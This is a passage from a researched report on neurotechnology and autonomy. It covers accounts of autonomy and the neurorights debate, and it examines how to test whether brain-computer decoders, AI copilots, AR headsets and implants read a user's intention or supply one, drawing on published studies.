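On relational accounts of autonomy, her autonomy depends on her position among other people. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that someone is not autonomous if others hold enough power over her, however content she may be. A clinic that took this view would ask who can change the settings and whether the woman is in a position to refuse an update. If the manufacturer owns the only software that works with her implant, she depends on its goodwill even if it never interferes and every desire she has is her own. Accounts based on endorsement or history leave out that dependence. But a relational account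 can leave out the effect on her ambition, since the pulses could have dulled it even if she had an honest doctor, a loving husband and a public clinic that would remove the implant on request. Critics also find such accounts paternalistic, because they allow outsiders to call a woman's considered choice unfree on the basis of her circumstances.

### Why control is not enough

The neuroethicist Andreas Schönau and colleagues would rather measure agency, the capacity to make choices and act on them. They treat it as a precondition of autonomy, since a device can affect someone's ability to act at all, and the question of whether an act was autonomous only arises if the person can act. They study agency through four dimensions: responsibility, privacy, authenticity and trust. They have written patient questions for each, such as whether patients feel they intentionally control the movements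 they make through the device.

Richter instead argues that agency depends on autonomy. Sugar dissolves and iron rusts, but neither acts. In his view, what a person does counts as action only if she can relate to it as her own doing, which requires autonomy. A study of agency that left out autonomy would therefore only describe behaviour.

He distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy. Handing a robber your wallet at once is operational, while considering whether to bluff is strategic. Moral autonomy involves answering to norms and taking responsibility. Machines can have the first two to some degree, so a patient can delegate such tasks to a device without losing moral autonomy. Richter applies these levels to a good person who has been brainwashed into doing wrong. That person still acts intentionally, and autonomously at the operational and strategic levels, but people would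 not hold her morally responsible.

The woman is in a similar position. She decides how to spend her day and plans sensibly for a life at home, so a questionnaire about control would show no problem. Schönau and colleagues may be right that losing the ability to act comes first in some patients. But in her case the clinic is unsure where her aims came from, and a high score for control can't resolve that.

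### Is stimulation worse than persuasion?

A friend who talked her out of teaching would also have changed what she wants, but few people would say he had wronged her. If stimulation with the same result does wrong her, the difference must lie in how it changes what she wants, or in something that usually accompanies that method.

The philosopher Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, denies that changing a brain is especially problematic just because the change is internal. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which is that things outside the head can be part of a mind. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who consults his notebook as other people consult their memories. If the notebook is part of his mind, rewriting it alters his mind.

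Heinrichs's *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (2017) quotes a strong and a weak version of Levy's parity principle. The strong version holds that, because the mind extends into external aids to thought, altering those aids is ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. The weak version claims parity only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to the brain alteration also apply to the external one. Heinrichs points out that the strong version needs an unstated premise, that everything that contributes to a mind has equal moral value. He doubts that taking Otto's notebook is morally equivalent to destroying the part of Otto's brain that remembers to use it. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and modifies the weak one.

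Levy's strongest argument needs only the weak version. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, a talk at Oxford, Levy (2016) argued that psychological influence can destroy a person's control as thoroughly as direct stimulation can, and that direct stimulation may be harmless. He added that, for the foreseeable future, psychological influence threatens autonomy far more often and more deeply. That is hard to deny, since far more people use gambling apps than have brain implants. A rule that covered only electrodes would therefore miss most threats to autonomy.

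Bublitz replies in *Why Means Matter* by distinguishing indirect interventions, which people perceive through their senses, from direct ones, which reach the brain by another route. People can look away from a poster, doubt an argument or ask a friend about it, but they can't look away from a pulse sent to the brain. He argues that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, because they regularly bypass a person's resistance. It should permit influence through the senses unless there is a specific reason against it. His strongest argument concerns free speech. If only the effect on the listener counted, a moving sermon and a covert pulse with the same effect would deserve the same treatment, and governments would have to judge how far each speaker had changed each mind.

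Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. His right against mental interference covers some actions that change a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. A friend's argument usually works only if she finds the reasons good, whereas the pulses would have dulled her ambition however good her reasons for teaching were. This criterion also covers subliminal images and loot boxes (randomised prizes in computer games), though both reach people through their senses.

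Douglas's line is better for judging whether an influence wrongs someone, but the route the influence took still matters as evidence. A woman who changed her mind after a conversation can usually remember the argument and reconsider it, whereas after stimulation she may have none to reconsider. A headset that learned which images calmed her, and showed them without telling her, could leave her with similarly little to reconsider. An assessor should therefore ask whether she could have noticed the influence and resisted it, whichever route it took.

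### Objections to new rights

Bublitz wants the law to protect minds but sees no need for new neurorights. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview with the Catalan university UOC, he says that freedom of thought and mental integrity are already rights and that governments should strengthen them. The best reply is Colarocco's *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, which argues that EU law protects the mind only as a by-product of protecting data, products and consumers. For example, companies can infer a personality profile from someone's online behaviour. Colarocco thinks this can make the person as easy to manipulate as neural access would, without using any data that the law treats as special. The two positions are compatible, because Bublitz is discussing broadly worded human rights and Colarocco is discussing more narrowly worded regulations.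 Governments could use the existing rights as grounds for closing the gaps in the regulations.

Critics also worry that rights will multiply until people take all of them less seriously. The lists of proposed rights do keep growing. *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a set of recommendations to the European Commission, calls for "identity integrity" as well as neurorights. Ienca and Andorno answer with the example of genetics, where international declarations recognised new rights, including a right not to know one's own genetic information. That precedent supports a new right where it protects something no older right covers. Courts could protect mental privacy under the existing right to privacy, so the precedent better supports a right to psychological continuity, though that is also one of the hardest to define.

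Vagueness is the most serious of these objections. Douglas and Forsberg admit that it is immensely difficult to say where the mind ends and which influences on it should count. They point out that bodily integrity has unclear boundaries too. Making someone retch by spiking his drink infringes it, but making him retch by telling a disgusting story does not. Courts have learned to handle such cases, but they had a long time to do so, and people usually know when someone has injured them, whereas a person who doesn't know that her mind has changed will not bring a case.

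Enthusiasm for new human rights in this area has cooled. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* describes the debate as apparently ending and notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for such rights from its website. In *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, Robertson, Higgins and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to June 2023 and found that only 7 of 51 guidance documents discussed neurorights, while 17 discussed agency and autonomy. None of the 51 reported involving people with lived experience, so patients had little say in which claims came first. The ideas behind the campaign persist in UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which affirms mental privacy and cognitive liberty, according to Curtis in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*.

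### What individual rights leave out

In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argued that protecting individuals' data misses a larger problem. Its statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, is about "neuro-AI infrastructures", the combined hardware, software, cloud services, business arrangements and practices through which companies and institutions collect neural data and reuse them to build and run AI-powered devices. The group compares the potential of these infrastructures to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape their users' language and thoughts.

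Suppose ten thousand patients each give valid consent to share their neural recordings. A company uses the recordings to train a model that becomes the standard software for mood implants. The company can then infer the moods of patients who never contributed data. A hospital that disagrees with the model's definition of a good mood has no other supplier. None of these steps has to violate anyone's rights, but one company's choices now affect everyone who uses a mood implant.

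The group does not reject rights. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations, which include protecting individuals against disproportionate control when others use their neural data, or inferences from them, in decisions with serious consequences. Another is to build public capacity to govern the infrastructure. The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses remain unevenly developed, so part of its case is a forecast. People would still need individual rights even if the infrastructure were well governed, because the system could work well for everyone except the woman, and she would then need a claim of her own.

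### What an assessor should protect

For a device like hers, the list is:

- Her choice to use the device or refuse it, including later changes in what it does. Frankfurt's account could accept her approval after the fact, while Mele's depends on what she arranged beforehand.
- Her neural signals and what others infer from them. The dispute is over whether this needs a new right.
- Her freedom from influence that she has not agreed to and that works regardless of her reasons. Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity applies only if the influence harms her, whereas Douglas and Forsberg's does not require harm. Bublitz would be stricter about an electrode than a screen, and Levy would not.
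- The origin of her aims, which an assessor can trace only with a record of what she wanted before surgery and what the device has done since. Christman and Mele think that origin matters to whether the aims are hers, and Frankfurt thinks it does not.
- Her independence from whoever runs the device. Relational accounts make this part of autonomy itself, while on the other accounts it is at most a safeguard.
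- Public control over the shared models and data behind the device. The European Group on Ethics thinks this needs its own policy, because individual rights do not secure it.

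## Checking whether the system reads an intention or supplies one

If a speech interface finishes a paralysed man's sentence, the words may come from his brain activity or from a model's prediction of what people usually say next. Listeners cannot tell which from a fluent sentence, and the man may not be able to either, because users cannot directly check how a model has interpreted their neural signals (verification asymmetry; Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). An assessor can find out by measuring how much the output changes when the signal changes.

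### How a decoder chooses words

A speech decoder usually has two parts. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used a neural network to turn brain activity into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model, which had learned from web text which words tend to follow which, then picked a likely sentence. Bayes' rule describes how the two sources of information combine:

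P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the user meant these words, given the signal. It is proportional (∝) to the probability of getting this signal if he meant them, multiplied by the prior, which is how probable the words were before the signal arrived.

Suppose a man means "I am angry", but the decoder's language model gives that sentence a prior probability of 10% and "I am hungry" 90%. A clear signal might be 50 times as likely if he meant "angry" as if he meant "hungry". The odds of "angry" become 50 × 1/9, or about 5.6 to 1, and the decoder prints the right word with 85% confidence. If an electrode shifts and the signal is only three times as likely under "angry", the odds drop to 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3. The decoder then prints "hungry" with 75% confidence, although the signal is still evidence for "angry". With no usable signal, its confidence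 in the wrong word rises to 90%, the language model's prior.

The mood implant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the woman has rated her mood 7 for months, and today her brain signals indicate a 3. If the model gives the signal a weight of 0.9 and her past average a weight of 0.1, it estimates 3.4. If the signal becomes noisy and the model changes those weights to 0.2 and 0.8, it estimates 6.2, which is close enough to her usual rating that a bad day looks ordinary.

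An assessor can measure how much of the output comes from the language model's prior by feeding the decoder a recording from a different sentence and seeing how much worse it does. In a related check, Kunz and colleagues paired decoded sentences with the wrong target sentences thousands of times to find the error rate expected by chance. They note that beating chance shows only that the output has some relation to the target. A harder test uses sentences to which the language model assigns low probability, because a decoder that relies on its prior will do much worse on them.

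A decoder working from scalp recordings has to rely more on its prior. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that EEG is better suited to recovering compressed meaning than to reconstructing whole sentences. Its system picks out keywords from the EEG, and a large language model writes a sentence around them. The study reports that the EEG contributed information about the particular sentence beyond what the language model could guess. But the model still has to supply the relations between the keywords. From "doctor", "angry" and "late", it could write that the doctor was angry because the patient was late, or that the patient was angry because the doctor was late.

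### What decoders have recovered

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues published a decoder for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The decoder needed hours of recordings for training and produced paraphrases instead of transcripts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite it as an example of how such systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts without a great deal of cooperation and training from the user.

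Later work has used far more data. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), led from Meta, describes a decoder trained on 723 people who read or heard five million words in three languages. It could decode some words that were absent from its training data. It did better with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, than with EEG, and it kept improving with more data. However, the participants were reading or hearing words that someone else had chosen, and decoding those is different from decoding words that a person intends to say.

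Kunz and colleagues came closer to reading intention. They worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex and had lost intelligible speech to ALS or a stroke. Three of them imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder printed its guess in real time. Every wrong, missing or extra word counted as an error. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54% across sessions of 15 to 29 sentences. All the participants who used the inner-speech decoder preferred it to attempting speech, which tired them.

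The researchers also tested whether they could detect inner speech that they had not asked for. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same order. Electrodes in a speech area revealed the direction of each arrow, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They did not reveal the direction of a single arrow, which she could remember without words, or the shape of a line drawing. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to memorise the arrows in words rather than as a picture.

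In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes. An ordinary language model is likely to predict "four" after "three", so it could have produced a convincing count by itself. Kunz and colleagues therefore used a language model that treated each number independently of the ones before it. The decoded numbers still rose during the trials, which is good evidence that the count came from the participants' brains.

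Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for instance, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the words were mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish the outputs because they could not tell whether these matched what anyone had been thinking.

These results qualify the reassuring claim that decoding requires cooperation. The participants had cooperated in training the decoders, but nobody asked them to produce inner speech during the counting and memory tasks. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined sentences at rates above chance. Someone who helps to train a speech interface could therefore later reveal more than she meant to.

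The researchers tested two ways to prevent this. The first uses a difference between attempted and imagined speech in a component of brain activity that they call "motor intent". They retrained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. In tests on recorded data only, it ignored those sentences and still decoded attempted speech. The second, for decoders of inner speech, is a mental password, a phrase the user thinks to unlock the system. In real-time tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the phrase or its absence 98.75% of the time.

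Some companies want to decode thoughts that the user has not put into words. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes the plans of Conduit, a start-up that trains thought-to-text models on recordings made without surgery. In a scene set in 2027, the wearer of a headband feels confused by a plot's labels, annoyed by a paragraph and curious about some equations. The company's model turns these "vague thoughts" into three specific requests and sends them automatically to an AI agent. To produce these requests, the model relies on its priors about language and what the wearer might say.

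That scene is a prediction. Bashkansky also claims that each tenfold increase in hours of data raises the similarity between the model's predictions and what people wrote by the same amount. This score measures similarity of meaning rather than errors, so a model can score well while getting a "not" wrong. Bashkansky compares the approach to satellite navigation, which combines a noisy position with a map. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because a navigation system built to place cars on roads will show a car in a field as being on the nearest road. The model could similarly replace a person's unusual thought with a more common one.

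### Signals that come before awareness

Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash, learned to play an on-screen piano by imagining the key presses. Besides the usual implant in the motor cortex, she had one in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. To her, the keys seemed to press themselves before she had thought about them, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* Richard Andersen, who led the trial, says the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play.

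If Andersen is right, the system read the player's intention correctly, yet she did not feel that she was the one playing. The system may instead have partly learned the tune. An assessor could distinguish these possibilities by asking her to hit a wrong note on purpose or stop halfway through. A system that reads intentions should do what she intends, while one that has learned the tune would tend to keep playing it.

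Even a correct early reading may not show that the person has decided, because people sometimes prepare actions and then drop them. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* found a preparatory signal before people silently produced a single speech sound, so people prepare even for speech they never say aloud. That signal shows that something is coming, but not what it is or whether the person will go through with it.

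Synchron, the stent-implant company, claims in unpublished work to have found an error signal that appears just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, told Scientific American that the system could use this signal to correct mistakes automatically, which would make it faster to use but would also mean that it acts on the user's behalf.

### Why most alarms can be false

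Whether that is a good idea depends on how often users make mistakes. Consider a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95% of real intentions, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of the time windows without one. Suppose that the intention is present in 2% of windows. In 10,000 windows:

- 200 contain the intention, and the detector catches 190 of them.
- 9,800 do not contain it, and the detector raises a false alarm in 490 of them.
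- The detector raises 680 alarms in all, of which 190, or about 28%, are correct.

If each window lasts one second, the user gets a false alarm about every 20 seconds. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.8%.

If Synchron's error detector had these invented accuracies and a user chose wrongly 2% of the time, about 72% of the automatic corrections would undo a choice she meant to make. The same detector might be useful if the system asked "Did you mean that?" instead of correcting her automatically.

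The mental password has the same problem. An accuracy of 98.75% is high for a test in which the phrase comes up often, but in daily life a user might think the phrase in only one window out of 1,000. If the detector were wrong in 1.25% of windows whether or not the phrase was present, only about 7% of unlocks would be deliberate. Kunz and colleagues did not measure false unlocks over whole days of ordinary thought, and an assessor should ask for that measurement before relying on such a password.

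### Copilots that share control

An AI copilot infers the user's goal from the situation and helps complete the action. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two copilots with three healthy people and one person with paralysed legs, all wearing EEG caps. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

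The paralysed participant moved a cursor left, right, up or down by attempting to move the left leg, the right leg or both legs, or by keeping still. A user who wants to move the cursor left also tends to look left, so a neural-network decoder could succeed by reading eye movements. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder on a task in which, for example, an attempted left-leg movement sent the cursor to the upper right. Afterwards they could not infer the target's position from the network's internal activity, which suggests that the network had learned the attempted movements rather than the direction of gaze.

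Without a copilot, the paralysed participant typically reached 88% of the targets and needed about 10 seconds for each. The cursor copilot knew the possible targets and had learned by trial and error in simulation to steer towards them. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that with the copilot, healthy participants hit targets at 2.1 times their rate without it, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times. So in a given period, about 74% of the paralysed participant's hits were ones the decoder alone would not have produced.

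In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to four marked places. The copilot found the blocks and places with a camera. Its simple rule was to grasp a block when the arm came near one and release it when the arm came near a marked place. The paralysed participant could not complete this task without the copilot but succeeded 93% of the time with it.

A copilot can make users faster without choosing their goal. In the cursor task, the eight targets were interchangeable, so the copilot had no basis for favoring one, and it mainly helped move the cursor to the target. On an ordinary screen, however, a copilot may rate "accept" as a more likely choice than "decline". An assessor should therefore measure how often users reach a target that the copilot rates as unlikely, and whether they can change their minds halfway.

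With language, the model has more room to supply the content. One Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft replies, which lets him converse at a typical speed. Nita Farahany told Scientific American that she suspects a chatbot involved in everything a person says would strongly influence what that person says, and that people absorb what they express into their identity. She offered no measurements. Researchers could start by recording how often the volunteer accepts the first suggestion and comparing that suggestion with what he writes, more slowly, on his own.

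### Feeling in control

Matt Angle, chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, asks whether users who hand over some control will feel detached from the action or begin to feel that they had wanted it all along. Experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action, are relevant to his question.

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man with tetraplegia who had two years' experience with an implant. The implant decoded which of four hand movements he intended, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce the movement. A screen showing a virtual arm hid his own arm. In half the trials, the researchers reversed the result, so that his hand closed when he tried to open it. Across 844 trials, he reported whether he had felt in control.

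| Feedback | Share of trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|
| Virtual hand moved as intended | 93.8% |
| Virtual hand did the opposite | 5.2% |
| Muscles moved as intended | 97.5% |
| Muscles did the opposite | 8.8% |
| Muscles moved as intended, virtual hand did the opposite | 68.9% |
| Virtual hand moved as intended, muscles did the opposite | 52.2% |

His feeling of control was a good guide when the result was simply the opposite of what he intended. When sight and touch disagreed, he felt in control in more than half of the trials, even though part of the result was wrong. These results come from one highly trained man. A later analysis of his recordings, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, also linked his sense of agency to brain rhythms before the movement.

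Copilots usually do roughly what the user wants, more smoothly than the user could, and seldom do the exact opposite. In an earlier study with a non-invasive interface, *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that people felt less in control when the feedback departed from their decoded brain activity. The exception was feedback that corrected a poorly controlled action, as a copilot does. A user's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence of how much a copilot contributed.

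Serino and colleagues also found that activity in the man's motor cortex reflected the movement he intended before his hand moved, but looked more like the movement the stimulation had produced once the muscles had moved. After the stimulation reversed his intended movement, the decoder gave a higher score to the action he had not intended. A company that tested its device by decoding brain activity after each action could therefore mistake the device's own effect for the user's intention. Tests of any device that moves the body should use signals recorded before the device acts, and a goal that the user or the researcher has set in advance.

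### What the safeguards cost

Angle describes AI assistance as a dial on which users trade agency for speed. Four safeguards turn it back towards agency, at different prices.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate trigger, such as a mental password | One extra step to unlock, then none until the system locks again | Misreadings while the system is unlocked, and false unlockings |
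| Confirmation before acting | An extra step for every action | A "yes" that the decoder also misreads, or that the user gives out of habit |
| Display of uncertainty | A glance, plus the time to correct doubtful words | Confident errors that come from the prior |
| Ban on acting from preconscious signals alone | The head start, which was hundreds of milliseconds in Smith's case | Errors in decoding conscious attempts |

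Asking for confirmation can save time if mistakes are common or slow to fix. If confirming takes 2 seconds and retracting a wrong message takes 30, confirmation saves time once more than one message in 15 is wrong. For irreversible actions, such as sending money, confirmation is worthwhile at much lower error rates. The "yes" should reach the system by a separate route if possible. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants could move only his eyes, but even an eye movement would confirm a message better than a second reading by the decoder that made the first guess.

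A display of uncertainty helps only if it separates the brain signal's contribution from the language model's prior. In the example of the angry man, "hungry, 75%" looks fairly safe. If the display also showed that the language model alone would have given "hungry" 90%, he could see that his brain signal had made the word less likely.

The ban on preconscious triggers is a minor drawback in typing or conversation and a larger one in tasks such as steering a vehicle. A system could still use the early signal to prepare an action, then wait for the conscious attempt before carrying it out. The ban has to cover the signal as well as the type of device. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active interfaces, which require a mental task such as imagining a movement, from passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary effort. Smith's piano was an active interface, but it still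 acted before she was aware of trying.

The mood implant is passive and has to adjust its pulses without the woman triggering or confirming each one. She could still confirm changes to the range of stimulation the model may use, and her clinic could require the implant to keep its current setting whenever its mood estimate is based mainly on her past average.

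## Checking what the system can make a person perceive

Someone whose neural decoder prints the wrong word can read it and object. If the system also changes what they see, hear or feel, they are less able to catch such errors. Assessors therefore need to know how large a change a system can produce and how likely the person is to notice it. Both vary greatly between headsets, eye implants and electrodes in the brain.

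### Through a headset

Headsets such as the Vision Pro film the room and show the wearer the processed video. The software can add an object by drawing it into the picture with a suitable shadow, remove one by drawing background over it, or alter one by giving it a new surface. *Reality Promises* (2025) describes a system that hides mobile robots from the wearer, so that the real objects the robots move seem to break the laws of physics.

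Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, tested additions and alterations on 26 people who thought they were trying out helpful apps. While the participants built a model from blocks, the headset added three copies of real blocks. Twenty-two people reached for at least one copy believing it was real, and five of them did the same with all three. In a tidying task, the headset drew flowers on a waste bin so that it looked like a flower pot, and 22 people gave up on throwing away the paper because they couldn't find a bin. The headset also drew pens in a water cup, which stopped 17 people from using it, and fruit in a file tray, which stopped only 7.

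Recognizing that an object was virtual did not always help. Eleven people could tell that the flowers were virtual, but they assumed the pot was virtual too and never considered that something real might be underneath. The headset also put virtual obstacles, such as a folding table, in people's way. Only 3 people took an obstacle for a real object, yet 23 walked around at least one, in some cases because it might have been hiding something real. Avoiding an obstacle for that reason was sensible, but it means a headset can change where people walk by showing them objects they don't think are real.

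In a shopping task, virtual logos and patterns on otherwise identical products influenced 22 or 23 of the 26 people, depending on the product. The study had no control group. This hardly matters for the bin, since few people would overlook one in plain view, but it matters more for the shopping task. People choosing between identical products have to choose on some basis, and the researchers judged the influence partly from people's own explanations.

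When participants noticed something odd, they first suspected a software bug or a feature of the experiment, and none first suspected that someone was interfering. They rated the usability of the apps with fake obstacles and logos at about 80 out of 100, and that of the apps with copied blocks and disguised containers at about 70. A high usability rating is therefore poor evidence that a headset is showing the room as it is.

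A headset can also replace the whole view. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) swapped the live camera picture for a 3D reconstruction of the same surroundings, which the researchers could then manipulate. None of the 20 participants noticed the swap, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. Even after learning that there had been a manipulation, participants could not detect the swap on a second run. With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice the swap could be as high as about 14%.

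In the virtual reality study *Inception Attacks* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues put a false copy of the headset's interface between 27 users and the apps they thought they were using. The copy deceived 26 of them, including people who used a headset every day. After the researchers explained the attack, half of the participants still could not identify anything unusual. The rest remembered small glitches, which they had attributed to the headset's normal performance.

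A companion could help expose a false view, but only if the same system doesn't control what the companion sees. *CAESAR* (2026) provides a test environment for this kind of problem. Several people wearing headsets carry out a search and rescue together. In the first user study, display delays affected how people performed and behaved.

Wearers have better ways to check what they see than looking harder. Wang and colleagues' participants found touch more reliable than sight, and anyone who can take the headset off can compare the views with and without it. heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes a proposed "reality button" that would hide everything virtual at once. The button would help only if a malicious app could neither block nor imitate it. The same article reports that an automatic detector caught almost 89% of the manipulations in a set of test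 images, but its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms.

### Through an implant in the eye

PRIMA, a retinal implant from Science Corp., also uses a camera on a pair of glasses. The glasses project the processed picture in near-infrared light onto a 2 mm by 2 mm chip under the retina. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into pulses of current, which stimulate nerve cells that survive after the light-sensitive cells have died.

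*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people, average age 79, who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. A year after surgery, 26 of the 32 people available for testing could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain was about 25 letters.

Much of this gain came from the software. Without zoom, participants' vision through the implant averaged 20/417, so they had to stand 20 feet from a letter that a normal eye can read from 417 feet. That is about the best that pixels of this size allow. By enlarging the picture up to 12 times, participants could read much smaller print. The trial had no control group, and Science Corp. both designed it and analysed the data. Participants' answers to a questionnaire showed no clear change in daily life. Nineteen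 participants had 26 serious adverse events between them, most of which resolved within two months.

PRIMA users see whatever the software sends to the chip. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* looks at ways to enhance faces, which are hard to make out at this resolution. Software that makes a faint smile easier to see could also draw a smile on a face without one. Nobody has tested whether PRIMA users would notice. They can check against their natural side vision, which the implant leaves intact and the transparent glasses don't block.

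### Through the cortex, in animals

Electrodes in the cortex bypass the eye. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome showed that stimulating the cortex could change a monkey's judgement of what it saw. They trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and to report the shared direction with an eye movement. Then they placed an electrode in the middle temporal area, where neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. When they applied a weak current, the monkeys more often chose the direction that the neurons near the electrode respond to, as if more dots were moving that way. The monkeys earned rewards for judging the real dots correctly, so they had nothing to gain by following the current.

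In a 1998 experiment by Ranulfo Romo and colleagues, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and reported which was faster. The researchers then replaced the second vibration with pulses of electric current in the part of the cortex that handles touch, matching the pulse rate to the vibration's frequency. The monkeys compared a real vibration with an artificial one about as well as they had compared two real ones.

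An electrode activates the neurons around it regardless of what they normally respond to. In 2019, two groups avoided this in mice by using optogenetics, which stimulates neurons with light. James Marshel and colleagues trained mice to respond differently to vertical and horizontal stripes and recorded which neurons responded more to each. Activating about 20 neurons that favored the same stripes could make a mouse behave as if it had seen them, even when the screen was blank. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues found that stimulating as few as two well-chosen neurons could activate a larger group and make a mouse lick for water, as it had learned to do when it saw a pattern.

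A mouse can't describe its experience, so we can't be sure whether it saw stripes or felt something else that it had learned to associate with water. Human volunteers can settle such questions, but far fewer of them have electrodes in the right places. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) compared stimulation in monkeys and people and found gaps in what researchers knew about its effects in different visual areas.

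### Shapes, faces and touch in people

Applying current to a person's visual cortex usually makes them see a phosphene, a spot or flash of light. The visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field, so the position of the electrode determines where the spot appears. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes early experiments in which phosphenes appeared as soon as the current began and vanished when it stopped.

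In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) found that phosphenes, the spots of light people see when their visual cortex is stimulated, did not combine into pictures as pixels do, as engineers had long assumed they would. When the researchers stimulated five electrodes at once, one participant saw two large blobs. So they stimulated the electrodes one after another, tracing a letter on the cortex as one might trace it on someone's palm. By splitting the current between neighbouring electrodes, they could also move the spot of light smoothly from one position to the next.

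One blind participant correctly named 14 of 15 patterns drawn from a set of five, and another named 37 of 40 drawn from a set of four. The study's summary gives a top speed of 86 shapes a minute, but the participant in that test only had to say whether a line was moving up or down. With three possible shapes, the rate was 30 a minute and accuracy was 92%.

In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (2021), Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues reported that a blind woman could recognise some letters even when they stimulated several electrodes at once. The electrodes may explain the difference from Beauchamp's results. Beauchamp's team used discs on the surface of the brain, which needed 2 milliamps in one blind participant and more in the other. Fernández's team used fine needles in the cortex, which needed an average of 0.067 milliamps when used one at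 a time. A weaker current spreads less, so neighbouring spots are less likely to merge. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the woman's 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 mm apart produced separate ones. With training, she recognised letters such as I, L and O. Surgeons removed the array after six months without complications.

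Electrical stimulation of the brain has also changed how a real object looked to at least one person. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated an area that responds to faces in a man who had electrodes in his brain because of epilepsy. He said that his doctor's features shifted until the doctor almost looked like someone else, while everything around the face stayed the same. The researchers did not choose what the face turned into, and it returned to normal when the current stopped.

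Work on touch has advanced in a similar way. Giacomo Valle and colleagues reported in 2025 that two people with spinal cord injuries felt edges and movement on the skin when electrodes stimulated the touch area of the cortex in planned patterns. In another study that year, Ceci Verbaarschot and colleagues let three paralysed people adjust the stimulation until it suited a virtual object, such as a cat or a key. The participants could later match the sensations to the objects without seeing them more often than chance, although they tended to confuse objects that feel alike. Seeing the object also contributed to what they felt, so a system that controlled both a headset and an implant might make a crude sensation more convincing.

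### How an encoder chooses the pulses

Researchers chose most of these patterns by hand, whereas an encoder searches for them. Let x be the image that the person should see, r(x) the neural response that the image would evoke in a working visual system, and f(s) the response that the encoder's model predicts for stimulation s. The encoder's task is to find

s* = argmin ‖f(s) − r(x)‖², for s in S

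Here argmin stands for the value of s that minimizes the squared difference, and S is the set of patterns the device can safely deliver.

Suppose the target is 10 spikes from one group of neurons, A, and none from a neighbouring group, B. The device has one electrode, and the model predicts that each unit of current will produce one spike in A and half a spike in B. With 10 units of current, A would fire 10 times as intended, but B would fire 5 times. The best compromise is 8 units, which produces 8 spikes in A and 4 in B. This error would remain even with a perfect model, because the electrode can't stimulate A without also stimulating B.

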